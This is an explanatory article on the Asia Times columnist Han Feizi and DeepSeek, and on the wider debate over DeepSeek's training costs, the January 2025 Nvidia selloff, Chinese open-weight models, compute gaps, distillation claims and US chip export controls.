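# Han Feizi's Asia Times columns on DeepSeek and Chinese open-weight AI models

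## Who writes as Han Feizi, and what did the columns say about DeepSeek?

Han Feizi is the pen name of a columnist at Asia Times, an English-language news site. The columns cover China's economy, its industry and its rivalry with the United States. DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company. Its models DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) came close to the best American systems of the time at a far lower price, and their success set off a steep fall in American technology shares. Both models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

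Web searches found no Han Feizi column about DeepSeek, or about AI at all. The searches paired the byline with DeepSeek, Nvidia, OpenAI, open-source models, "AI bubble" and AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the mental work people do). They did not cover Qwen or Kimi, the model families of the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot, or a complete list of the columnist's work, so such a column may still exist. The column found closest in time to the release of DeepSeek's V3 is a piece on Chinese warplanes, published a week later, on 2 January 2025. It is good evidence of how Han Feizi thinks about national strength, but not of a view on AI.

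### The columnist

Most of what Asia Times has disclosed about Han Feizi comes from Bradley K. Martin, an associate editor, who wrote about the new contributor in Asia Times after readers argued about him on Reddit. One of them had claimed that a staff writer invented him. Martin describes him as a Beijing-based veteran of the financial industry whose columns give a detailed picture of life in the Chinese diaspora. Martin had never spoken to Han Feizi and did not know his real name, but Han Feizi had revealed it to a couple of other senior editors, who told Martin that he is ethnic Chinese. Martin's assurance that the columnist is a real person is therefore second-hand, though it comes from people in a position to know. Martin gives no reason for the pseudonym and says readers can wait for Han Feizi to explain it.

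The original Han Feizi, also called Han Fei, was a philosopher of the third century BCE and the best-known thinker of the Legalist school, which taught that a state should rely on strict laws, rewards and punishments rather than on the virtue of its rulers. Pen names are rare at Asia Times, according to Martin, but David P. Goldman wrote there as "Spengler", after the author of *The Decline of the West*, and revealed his identity in 2009.

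Martin also told the same Reddit reader, who had taken Asia Times for a mouthpiece of Western business, that the site's largest shareholder is Chinese. Martin does not name the shareholder or describe any influence on what the site publishes. The shareholder's nationality is relevant because the columnist is bullish on China, but it doesn't show that anyone tells him what to write.

In his columns, Han Feizi writes about himself in the third person and likes a rude joke. One early piece in Asia Times has him steeling himself for the rough manners of Beijing, where he has shoved his way through queues and once joined a brawl fought with steel rebar. He then reads an *Atlantic* article by David Brooks that lists China among the world's high-trust societies, alongside the Netherlands and Sweden, and chuckles. The piece on warplanes has the same tone, and some of its claims are easier to weigh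 with that tone in mind.

### DeepSeek and open weights

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund in the eastern city of Hangzhou that trades by algorithm. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that funds of this type profit by acting on information a few billionths of a second before their rivals. They therefore have reason to employ people who can get more speed out of a data centre, skills that are also useful to an AI company. The *Financial Times*, which CSIS cites, reported that by mid-2022 High-Flyer had also acquired more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced AI chips in the world.

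DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, a public app on 15 January 2025 and R1 on 20 January, according to Liu and Qu's *The sudden rise of DeepSeek shakes the fundamental logic of AI investment* (2025), a cover story in the Chinese magazine *Caixin Weekly*. V3 is a general-purpose language model. DeepSeek made R1, a reasoning model, by training V3 further to write out its working at length before answering, which helps most with mathematics and programming. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, an essay for a Stanford University policy programme, Mok rated V3 level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and R1 level with OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, at "a minor fraction of the price". On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly a fifth of its market value.

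A language model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer sets by training and that determine how the model responds to text. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-4o and o1 on its own servers and sold access, while DeepSeek put the weights of V3 and R1 online. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) defines open-weight models as ones that users can download, customise and run on their own systems. Times Higher Education's *Moats are still shallow stakes are much higher* says these models appeal to universities and companies because they offer control, with no usage bill and nobody logging the questions. Someone still has to pay for the machines. People who study misuse worry because a developer cannot see what others do with a downloaded copy and cannot recall it.

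Liu and Qu call the DeepSeek models "open source", as most of the press did. Strictly, an open-source model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights, so "open-weight", which requires only the weights, is the safer term for V3 and R1.

### The warplanes column

On the day DeepSeek released V3, China flew two new warplanes over populated areas where people could film them. Han Feizi's column about the flights, "China's mystery warplanes: head fake or another Sputnik moment?", ran in Asia Times on 2 January 2025. A head fake is a feint in sport, and Sputnik was the 1957 Soviet satellite that startled the United States into spending heavily on science and engineering. The question in the title is whether China was bluffing or had pulled ahead.

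Han Feizi opens his Asia Times column with a scene from *Thirteen Days*, a film about the Cuban missile crisis, in which the defence secretary tells an admiral that the naval blockade of Cuba is a language Kennedy is using to talk to Khrushchev. Han Feizi argues that the flights are also a language, which Xi Jinping is using to talk to Donald Trump, then president-elect. To work out the message, he asks whether each country is smart or stupid, which gives four cases.

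| Case | What the flights are | The American response |
|---|---|---|
| China smart, US smart | Genuine aircraft, on show because Beijing has good reason to think American engineering is in a bad state | Washington accepts that it is outmatched, withdraws from Asia for a time and rebuilds |
| China smart, US stupid | Possibly a bluff with demonstrators that are decades from service | Washington pours money into defence and wastes it |
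| China stupid, US smart | Chest-thumping with technology the US has long had | Washington sends its own advanced aircraft to Asia and watches China fail to answer |
| China stupid, US stupid | A cobbled-together show of immature technology | Washington test-flies a half-ready prototype, and two nuclear powers misjudge each other |

He rules out the last case because China's economy has grown more than 45-fold in real terms since 1979, when the country last fought a war. (Over 45 years that is a little under 9% a year.) He reasons that no government of imbeciles could have managed such growth in peace. The same reasoning rules out the third case, although he does not say so. He is much less kind about the United States. He thinks it quite likely that Washington is stupid, based partly on an article by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, that described the Middle East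 as quieter than it had been in decades. *Foreign Affairs* published it five days before the Hamas attack on Israel. The rest of his evidence is the country's habit of war. By his count, the US has been at war for over 95% of its history and has suffered serious setbacks only in the past 50 or 60 years.

Still, he thinks China should hope for a smart America, because a nuclear power in a death spiral might lash out. A smart America would see that it cannot compete militarily in Asia, that its industries and institutions have become "too degraded and ossified" for the burdens of empire, and that its security in North America leaves it perfectly placed to retreat and rebuild.

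The claim about American decline is central to the column, but the grid supports it less than it seems to. In both surviving cases, a smart China already knows that the US is weak. Han Feizi infers that the US is weak because China dared to show off, and he infers from China's record of growth that it would not show off rashly. But a government that runs an economy well can still misjudge a rival's engineers, or fly a new aircraft for reasons that have little to do with the rival, such as morale at home. He presents the exercise as partly a game that includes "idle speculation" and "armchair expertise", and he allows that several explanations may hold at once.

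His independent evidence for the decline is thinner. He mentions that the American programme for a sixth-generation fighter was in serious trouble, and he blames decades of corruption and poor schooling for the state of the arms industry. He also says that total defence spending equals about 25% of industrial output in the US and about 4% in China. He argues that a defence industry is a parasite on commercial industry, so a country that answers the flights with a bigger military budget takes engineers and factories away from the base it most needs to repair. He writes that Reagan pushed the Soviet Union into that trap and that China could do the same to the US. He names no source for the two percentages, and the American figure overstates how much of the country's industry the military absorbs, because a defence budget also pays for wages, health care and fuel. The gap between the two countries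 is wide enough that much of it might well remain under a fairer measure, but the column's only evidence that it amounts to a death spiral is the Soviet analogy.

The last part turns to the Industrial Party, a current of Chinese opinion that judges a country by what it can engineer and build. Its adherents call their opponents, people on the left and the right who argue about political ideals, the Sentimental Party. Han Feizi quotes Wang Xiaodong, a leading Industrial Party intellectual, on the first appearance of the J-20 stealth fighter fourteen years earlier. Wang had passed on a young person's remark that the right would have said China could not develop such an aircraft without constitutional government, and the left would have said it needed the freedoms of mass debate and wall posters that people had during the Cultural Revolution. "But we have a fourth-generation fighter! How can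 they explain that?" China's military counts the J-20 as fourth-generation, while Western analysts count it as fifth.

Han Feizi thinks the flights of December 2024 vindicate Wang. They do refute the claim that China could not build such aircraft without political reform. They are weaker evidence that political arrangements don't matter to a country's success, which is closer to his conclusion. His own grid also includes the possibility that the aircraft are demonstrators decades from service, in which case he is celebrating too early.

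He ends with a prediction by Wang, whose dismissal of the Sentimental Party he calls "prescient". Wang had written that other countries might have united to contain China ten years earlier, but that by then they could not do so even with all their forces combined. This is the closest the column comes to a forecast, and it includes no date or figure that could be used to prove it wrong. Han Feizi's own claim that the US is outmatched in the "medium term" is just as vague. He does not apply Wang's line to American export controls on AI chips, though a reader in 2026 might be inclined to. The column never mentions AI, let alone its safety or misuse, and the catastrophe he has in mind is nuclear war.

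His silence about V3 also means little, because DeepSeek was not yet big news. The AI listing of Asia Times, which goes back to November 2024, has no headline naming the company until 27 January, 32 days after the release. DeepSeek would in any case have been an awkward example for the Industrial Party because, although it had the engineers, it was a private hedge fund's side project and gave its product away.

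Han Feizi kept writing in 2025. Asia Times ran "Trump trade war: It's worse than a crime, it's a blunder" on 21 April and "C'mon Nobel Committee, Zhu Rongji is 96, do the right thing!", about the former Chinese premier, on 15 October. Neither headline suggests a column about AI.

### Other Asia Times writers on DeepSeek

Asia Times covered DeepSeek so heavily that a reader could easily credit an argument from the site to the wrong writer. Its DeepSeek tag lists 28 pieces between 30 January and 10 March 2025, none of them by Han Feizi. His name is also missing from the site's China listing for 25 January to 20 February, when the shock was greatest. This makes it less likely that he wrote about DeepSeek at the time, but doesn't rule it out, because the site's tags are patchy. Ambuj Tewari's "How DeepSeek revolutionized AI's cost calculus", of 30 January, is under the DeepSeek tag but missing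 from the AI listing for the same period. Martin also called Han Feizi an occasional contributor, so a gap of some weeks is not unusual.

Yong Jian wrote seven of the 28 pieces, mostly news reports on subjects such as state-owned firms adopting DeepSeek, calls in Washington for a ban, and possible military uses. The headline of the report on military uses, published on 1 March, comes closest to the subject of misuse. Jeff Pao looked into where the engineers of DeepSeek and Qwen had come from, and described Alibaba's Qwen3 in Asia Times in May as "a smart kid prone to hallucinations".

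The opinion writers took different views of DeepSeek. Francesco Sisci wrote of the "profundity" of the challenge to America. Henry Kressel said DeepSeek's revelation had been "only a matter of time". Nilesh Jasani could claim to have seen it coming, having written in Asia Times on 6 December 2024, almost three weeks before V3, about Chinese AI developers "doing more with less". Nigel Green took DeepSeek as proof that Trump's tariffs would fail. Peter Howson disputed the idea that DeepSeek would make AI greener, citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total when each job needs less of it. On 3 February, Goldman, who used to write as Spengler, and the physicist Steve Hsu asked whether DeepSeek would "deep-six the US economy".

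## Was DeepSeek as cheap as reported, and did that justify the Nvidia selloff?

No Han Feizi column on DeepSeek's costs or Nvidia's shares has been found, so this section draws on the wider public debate. The claims there were that DeepSeek matched America's best models for under $6 million, and that Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, was therefore worth several hundred billion dollars less. The cost claim is true only in a much narrower sense than most people understood, and the claim about Nvidia looks weak in hindsight.

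### Where the $5.6 million comes from

The reported training cost comes from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published with the model in December 2024. DeepSeek multiplied the GPU-hours used in the training run (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The processor was the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market.

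| Stage | What happens | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The model learns to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | The model learns to handle longer inputs, up to about 128,000 tokens | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | Example answers and reinforcement learning bring the model's replies closer to what people want | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
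| Total | | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The figure includes post-training, contrary to what some critics say, though the amount is so small that leaving it out would hardly matter. DeepSeek says in the same passage that the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments". Ablations are test runs in which engineers remove or change one part of a design to see what it contributes. Because the figure is calculated only from GPU-hours and rent, it also excludes salaries, payments for data and the cost of running the model once people start to use it. During post-training, DeepSeek passed on to V3 some of the reasoning ability of a model from the R1 series, and the figure doesn't include the cost of making that earlier model.

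The rent is hypothetical, because DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s. Doubling the rent would bring the total to about $11 million, and the headlines would have been much the same.

The reported GPU-hours are harder to doubt, because anyone can check them against the size of the model. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on the cluster, so pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, or about 55 days. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token, so the whole run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly 340 trillion operations a second per chip, about a third of the H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A well-run cluster can reach that speed, so a hidden stock of chips isn't needed to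 explain the run.

### How DeepSeek saved computation

The largest saving comes from a design called a mixture of experts. An ordinary language model uses every parameter to process every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about one eighteenth, on any given token. Most of the parameters are in layers that DeepSeek split into 256 small networks, the "experts". For each token, a component called the router scores how well each expert in the layer suits it, picks the eight with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the better matches. The share of parameters in use is higher than eight in 256 because some parts of the model work on every token, among them the shared experts that *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on building variants of DeepSeek's models, describes as capturing general patterns. Training computation grows with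 the number of parameters in use, so V3 needed about as much per token as an ordinary model of 37 billion parameters while having room for far more knowledge.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router can send most tokens to a few experts, so the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. The usual fix is to penalise uneven use during training, but a heavy penalty makes the model worse because the router then sends tokens to less suitable experts. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bias to each expert's routing score. The bias affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their outputs get. After every training step, the system slightly lowers the bias for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

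DeepSeek also cut the cost of training V3 by doing many of the calculations with eight-bit numbers instead of the usual sixteen-bit ones, which lets the chips move less data and calculate faster. Rounding errors can build up over weeks of training, so DeepSeek kept higher precision where errors would do the most harm. By its own account, it was the first to show that training with eight-bit numbers works on a model this large.

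According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*, the H800 computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. This can slow a mixture-of-experts model, since the eight experts that a token needs may sit on different machines. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe that lets the chips calculate while data is in transit, which hides most of the delay. DeepSeek also never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and repeat work during the run.

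V3's compressed attention memory mainly makes the model cheaper to use, and does less to explain the $5.6 million training figure. As a language model generates text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token, and uses them to calculate how much each token matters for the next word. In a long conversation these take up much of a chip's memory, which limits how many users the chip can serve. V3 instead stores one much shorter list of numbers per token, plus a small one for the token's position, and reconstructs the keys and values from it. DeepSeek reports that the model performs about as well as it would if it stored the full keys and values.

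Such savings help explain DeepSeek's low prices. Engelsberg Ideas' *China’s AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* calculates that a dollar bought 27 times as many tokens from R1 as from OpenAI's o1, though it rates R1 less capable overall. The gap in running costs could be much smaller, because OpenAI's price included whatever profit margin it chose, while DeepSeek may have accepted a thin margin or none.

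### The wider bill, and the wrong comparisons

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimates DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. It believes DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, share access to around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The firm estimates that DeepSeek has spent over $500 million on Nvidia chips alone, according to the *Financial Times* story in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Has Spent Over $500 Million on Nvidia Chips*.

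The $1.6 billion server bill is nearly 300 times the $5.6 million cost of the V3 run, but both numbers can be right. The $5.6 million is roughly what someone who already had the training method would pay to repeat the run on rented machines. The $1.6 billion is an outside estimate of the cost of owning the machines used to develop such methods, serve the models to the public and, in this case, trade shares. An investor asking whether a newcomer with $6 million could have produced V3 needed the larger figure, or something close to it.

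The worst confusion came from comparing the cost of one Chinese training run with an American company's total spending. Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* still did this in November 2025. It compares an estimated $4.6 million for training Moonshot's Kimi K2 with the billions that OpenAI spends on research and development, and concludes that China is "in a different universe". The training estimate leaves out Moonshot's own research spending. The article also compares prices, which is fairer. A million tokens of output cost $15 from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $2.50 from Kimi K2 Thinking. That sixfold difference is large, but far smaller than the gap between the training estimate and OpenAI's research budget.

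Reporters also attached the number to the wrong model. The NZ Herald wrote that DeepSeek claimed to have trained R1 in under two months for $5.6 million, but those figures are for V3. DeepSeek gave no figure for R1 until September 2025, when a paper in *Nature* put it at $294,000, according to a Reuters story preserved in Slashdot's *China's DeepSeek Says Its Hit AI Model Cost Just $294,000 To Train*. That figure is less astonishing than the original claim because R1 started from V3, so the $294,000 can only be the cost of the extra step. The two runs together cost about $5.9 million, again excluding the research behind them.

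Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, called DeepSeek's cost claims "exaggerated" in February 2025, according to a headline in Fortune. That is a fair criticism of much of the coverage but a less fair one of DeepSeek's paper, which states the assumption behind its dollar figure and the main cost that figure leaves out.

AI developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability, because they keep finding better designs, data and training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. V3 came out seven and a half months after GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that Mok rated level with it. At that rate, a developer who kept pace with the field would by then have needed about a third of the computation that went into GPT-4o to match it. OpenAI has never said how much computation GPT-4o took, so outsiders can't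 tell whether DeepSeek beat the trend, or by how much.

Public estimates of the computation used to train the American company Anthropic's Claude models have also typically been too high, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, a ceiling about 30 times V3's total, and Kaplan credits most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. These figures don't directly show what American models cost in 2024, but they are a reason to suspect that many people who marvelled at the $5.6 million were comparing a published number with an inflated guess.

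### The selloff of 27 January

V3's cost had been public for a month when the selloff began. During that month, DeepSeek released its app and R1. Mauldin Economics (2025), an investment newsletter, saw signs of unease in the days before the crash. Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres, should have sent AI shares to new records. They rose on the news but stayed well below record highs, and most had lost their gains by the evening of Friday 24 January.

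On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, which IRIS's *The Emergence of a Chinese AI Superpower* (2025) calls a record. (Mok gives 18%.) The company lost $589 billion in market value. The Philadelphia Semiconductor index, which tracks chip companies, fell 9.2% in its worst day since March 2020, and investors who had bet against those shares made $6.75 billion.

Nvidia rose almost 9% the next day, recovering a little less than half of the loss. The shares slumped again in April over Trump's tariffs and did not return to their 24 January price until June. By the end of 2025, however, Nvidia made up a larger share of the S&P 500 than any other company had since the data began in 1981, according to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*.

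Nvidia's sales never fell the way investors seemed to expect during the selloff. Revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, the day before the crash. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, it was $115.8 billion, nearly three times as much and about double the $57.0 billion of a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of that. The company expects about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

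### Cheaper models and the demand for chips

Investors had more than one reason to sell. The simplest was that if two months on 2,048 second-tier chips was enough to train an excellent model, companies planning far larger clusters had ordered too many chips, and Nvidia's orders would shrink.

Mauldin Economics described a subtler worry about profit. Share prices had rested on the belief that spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars would give the American companies ever-bigger "moats", or advantages rivals can't easily copy. If a rival can copy the product cheaply, the spending won't pay for itself, and sooner or later the companies will cut it, however useful the chips are. The *Financial Times* story also mentioned a threat to Nvidia's own moat. DeepSeek's engineers had shown that they could write code without Cuda, the Nvidia software that keeps many developers tied to its chips,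 although they ran that code on Nvidia's chips.

The reply to the argument about volume came within a day and relied on the Jevons paradox, which Peter Howson also cited in Asia Times. Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI’s trillion-dollar assumption* (2025), a *Fast Company* article, reports the same argument about AI. If advanced models need less computation, many more developers can afford to build them, and together they may buy more chips than before. Reasoning models such as R1 add to this demand because they do much of their computing after training, when they work through a question at length. Nvidia said in a statement that such models need "significant numbers" of its processors. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that investors had got it wrong, according to another Fortune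 headline. Nvidia had a commercial interest in making this argument, but that doesn't affect whether it is correct.

The effect of a price cut on total spending depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. With an elasticity of 1.3, a 1% price cut raises the quantity bought by about 1.3%. If the elasticity, *e*, is constant, a tenfold fall in price multiplies the quantity by 10^*e* and total spending by 10^(*e* − 1).

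| Elasticity | Quantity of AI work after a tenfold price fall | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times as much | Halves |
| 1.0 | 10 times as much | Stays the same |
| 1.3 | 20 times as much | Doubles |

People use more AI in every row, so growth in use alone doesn't show which side was right. The same multipliers apply to chips. If each task needs a tenth of the computation and people run 20 times as many tasks, they need twice as many chips. If they run only five times as many tasks, they need half as many chips. Investors who sold because they expected Nvidia to sell fewer chips were in effect betting on an elasticity below one, while people who cited Jevons were betting on an elasticity above one.

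Later spending looks like the bottom row. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta spent more than $320 billion on AI in 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2025). For 2026, Tech Trenches reports, the four largest cloud companies told investors to expect roughly $725 billion of capital spending. The two figures may not cover the same things, and the second is a plan, but the increase is too large for a difference in definitions to explain. If the price of a given piece of AI work fell sixfold in the latest year, in line with Ho and colleagues' estimate of efficiency, and nothing else changed, the doubling of Nvidia's revenue would imply an elasticity of about 1.4.

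Models also became much more capable, and people found new uses for them after January 2025, which would have raised demand at any price. An elasticity of 0.7 would fit the same revenue if those other causes had multiplied demand by about three and a half. Chip orders also reflect what buyers expect to sell in later years, and for a while a bubble would produce the same figures as a lasting boom. The spending shows that cheaper models didn't prevent the growth in chip sales, which is enough to refute the argument about volume, but it doesn't prove that they caused it.

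Selling may still have been reasonable. A 17% fall is about what one would expect if investors saw a one-in-three chance that Nvidia was worth half as much, and that chance may have been real even though the bad outcome never arrived. The sellers are easier to fault for reacting to the cost figure, which was a month old and covered a single run. Some of the saving also came from progress that the whole field was making.

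The worry about moats holds up better, because Nvidia's sales aren't evidence against it. Nvidia gets paid whether or not its customers earn their money back, and companies with no lasting lead over one another may well buy more chips for fear of falling behind.

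## Did Chinese open-weight models end the American lead in AI?

Han Feizi's claim that China outmatches the United States is about military power in Asia, not AI. Extending that claim to AI would require showing that Chinese models keep pace with the best American ones, that people choose them freely, and that China has enough chips to stay competitive. By late 2026, Chinese models were probably a few months behind and were popular with developers who wanted low prices, but China still had far less computing power than the United States.

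### The best models

People who think the lead has gone point mainly to Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. In *China has all but caught up*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it largely on a par with the best American models and said that American shares fell partly because of it. Kimi K3 fit his argument, which he had made since 2023, that AI companies have no lasting advantage over one another and will end up in a price war.

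In August, the research firm Rhodium Group published a more detailed assessment, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The report divides the AI industry into eight layers and compares China with a bloc it calls the G7+, rather than with the United States alone.

| Layer | Who is ahead |
|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China, by a long way |
| Energy | China |
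| Semiconductors | G7+, by a long way |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+, by a long way |
| AI models | Neither |
| Connectivity infrastructure | G7+, slightly |
| Connected devices | China, by a long way |
| Digital applications and services | G7+, by a long way |

Models are the only layer in which they found the two sides level.

In Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the technology commentator Alvin Graylin estimates that Chinese models have gone from 12 to 14 months behind American ones to two or three months behind. This is his own judgement, not a test result, and he is enthusiastic about the Chinese models. *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, a 2026 *Fortune* commentary by Shao and Graylin, names Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Zhipu) as models that are changing how people think about AI.

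Estimates of the gap depend on their timing. The gap is smallest on the day a Chinese company releases a strong model and widens again as American companies release theirs. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 first, so the near-parity of July may not have lasted until December.

The estimate also depends on which American models count. A 2026 Brookings discussion of Chinese open-source AI described the gap as much smaller than people had thought. One speaker said many had expected China to need months, or more than a year, to match Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, but that this, in effect, "might now be around the corner". The speaker was impressed by China's progress but still thought China had not yet matched the strongest American system.

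### Computing power

Chinese companies have come this close with far fewer chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) at the end of 2025, and China 4.6 million. The United States would then have about three times as many chips, and its chips are also better. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay, compares total calculations per second and puts American computing power at ten times China's. If both figures are right, the average chip in the United States is about three times as powerful as the average chip in China.

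Spending plans suggest that the gap will not close soon. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to a House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. Chan attributes China's shortage of computing power to limited capital as well as export controls, which suggests that Chinese companies would still have less computing power than American ones if Washington lifted the controls.

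*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has less capacity because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work for the same energy. Electricity is not the constraint, as China has it in abundance. Comparing two sites can't give the ratio between two countries, but it does bear on whether China can concentrate enough of its computing power in one place, which CSIS considers more important than the national totals.

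Huawei's chips have become more useful. In February 2025, RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson*, by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, called them uncompetitive. Huawei's Ascend 910B was only 1.2 times as fast as the chip before it, while the leading companies were tripling performance with each generation. By December 2026, DeepSeek was reporting that the newer Ascend 950 handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. The work of answering users' questions is easier to move to a new chip than training, in which thousands of processors must work in step for weeks. Moving it to Huawei chips still helps DeepSeek, because it frees Nvidia chips for other uses.

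The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap between the models would suggest. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer with a tenth of a rival's computation would need about 15 months to match its model. RAND gives a slower rate, with the computation needed for a given result halving every eight months, which would make the delay about 27 months. Even at the faster rate, Graylin's gap of two or three months would fit a developer with about two thirds of its rival's computation, not a tenth.

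Part of the explanation is that a country uses most of its chips for things other than its best model's training run. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, about 60,000 H800s could perform 10^26 operations in two months. That many operations is Kaplan's ceiling for most of the 2026 Claude models, and 60,000 chips is little more than 1% of CSIS's total for China. A rich Chinese company can therefore get enough chips for a training run of this size. It is less able to run the failed experiments that come first, which RAND compares to a chemist trying many mixtures before settling on a formula, or to serve hundreds of millions of users afterwards.

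### Copying from American models

Another explanation for the small gap, offered by American critics, is that Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. This can save a great deal of computation because the weaker model learns from finished answers. Developers often distill their own models, as DeepSeek did with V3. The critics object to distilling a competitor's model, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid.

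OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek. The Brookings discussion also attributes some of the newer Chinese models' progress to distillation. In a 2025 article for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, Thomas Duesterberg argued more broadly that Chinese AI relies heavily on American technology, data and expertise, and that its challenge to the United States therefore has "a shoddy foundation".

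DeepSeek responded in the *Nature* paper on R1 that V3 had learned from ordinary web pages. It said that many of these pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but that including them was unintentional. This is plausible, since such text was common on the web by 2024, but outsiders can't check it without the training data, which DeepSeek has not released.

The technical evidence partly supports DeepSeek. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it and trained R1 to imitate it. DeepSeek also built an experimental version, R1-Zero, by rewarding V3 for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics, without showing it any worked solutions. And distillation does not explain the designs that made V3 cheap to train, since nobody can learn from a model's answers how to balance work across 256 experts or calculate with eight-bit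 numbers. This evidence does not rule out distillation in the later models from Moonshot or Zhipu, or some copying in V3.

If the charge is true, it is a reason to doubt that the American lead has ended. A company that learns from a rival's answers needs the rival to build a better model first, and it can't learn from a model that the rival keeps private. The practice would also add to the worry about moats, since rivals could sell something similar a few months after each advance. American companies can learn from DeepSeek too, because it publishes its methods. RAND points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can apply them with far more chips.

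### The dispute over export controls

The United States first restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. DeepSeek's success set off an argument about whether this had been a mistake. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after the Nvidia selloff, argued that the controls might be speeding up the progress they were meant to slow. American companies could buy more chips and so had little reason to use them carefully, while Chinese engineers had to focus on efficiency. Once China learns to make its own advanced chips, which Brookings regards as inevitable, it will have both the chips and the better methods. The commentary adds that the controls leak anyway, through a black market and Chinese companies renting machines abroad.

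RAND replied a week later that V3 revealed a gap in the 2022 controls but did not show that well-made controls can't work. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which complied with those controls but computed as fast as the restricted H100. The Commerce Department noticed the problem within a month but did not ban the H800 until October 2023. DeepSeek's parent had also bought its 10,000 A100s before the restrictions. RAND argues that if the department had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance.

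RAND is right about V3, but its answer to the claim that scarcity breeds innovation is less complete. It argues that if having less computing power led to better ideas, poor start-ups would lead the industry. Brookings's argument depends only on the weaker claim that scarcity changed what Chinese engineers worked on. DualPipe supports that claim, because DeepSeek developed it to cope with the slow connections that American rules had imposed on the H800. But DualPipe mostly made up for a handicap that American companies didn't have. The efficiency gains that would help anyone, such as those from the mixture of experts, were part of a trend that RAND traces back 12 years, to long before the controls. RAND also quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who named "the embargo on high-end chips" as the company's main constraint, which suggests that he didn't think the embargo was helping.

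RAND also said that the controls needed time. In the nearly two years since, the gap between the models has shrunk, if Graylin is roughly right. That counts against anyone who expected the controls to have held Chinese models well behind by now. But the controls were never airtight. According to Chatham House, Chinese companies were still getting banned chips in late 2025 through smuggling and third countries. The best Nvidia chip they could buy legally then was the H20, and users of Nvidia's newest chips may have had up to 15 times as much computing power.

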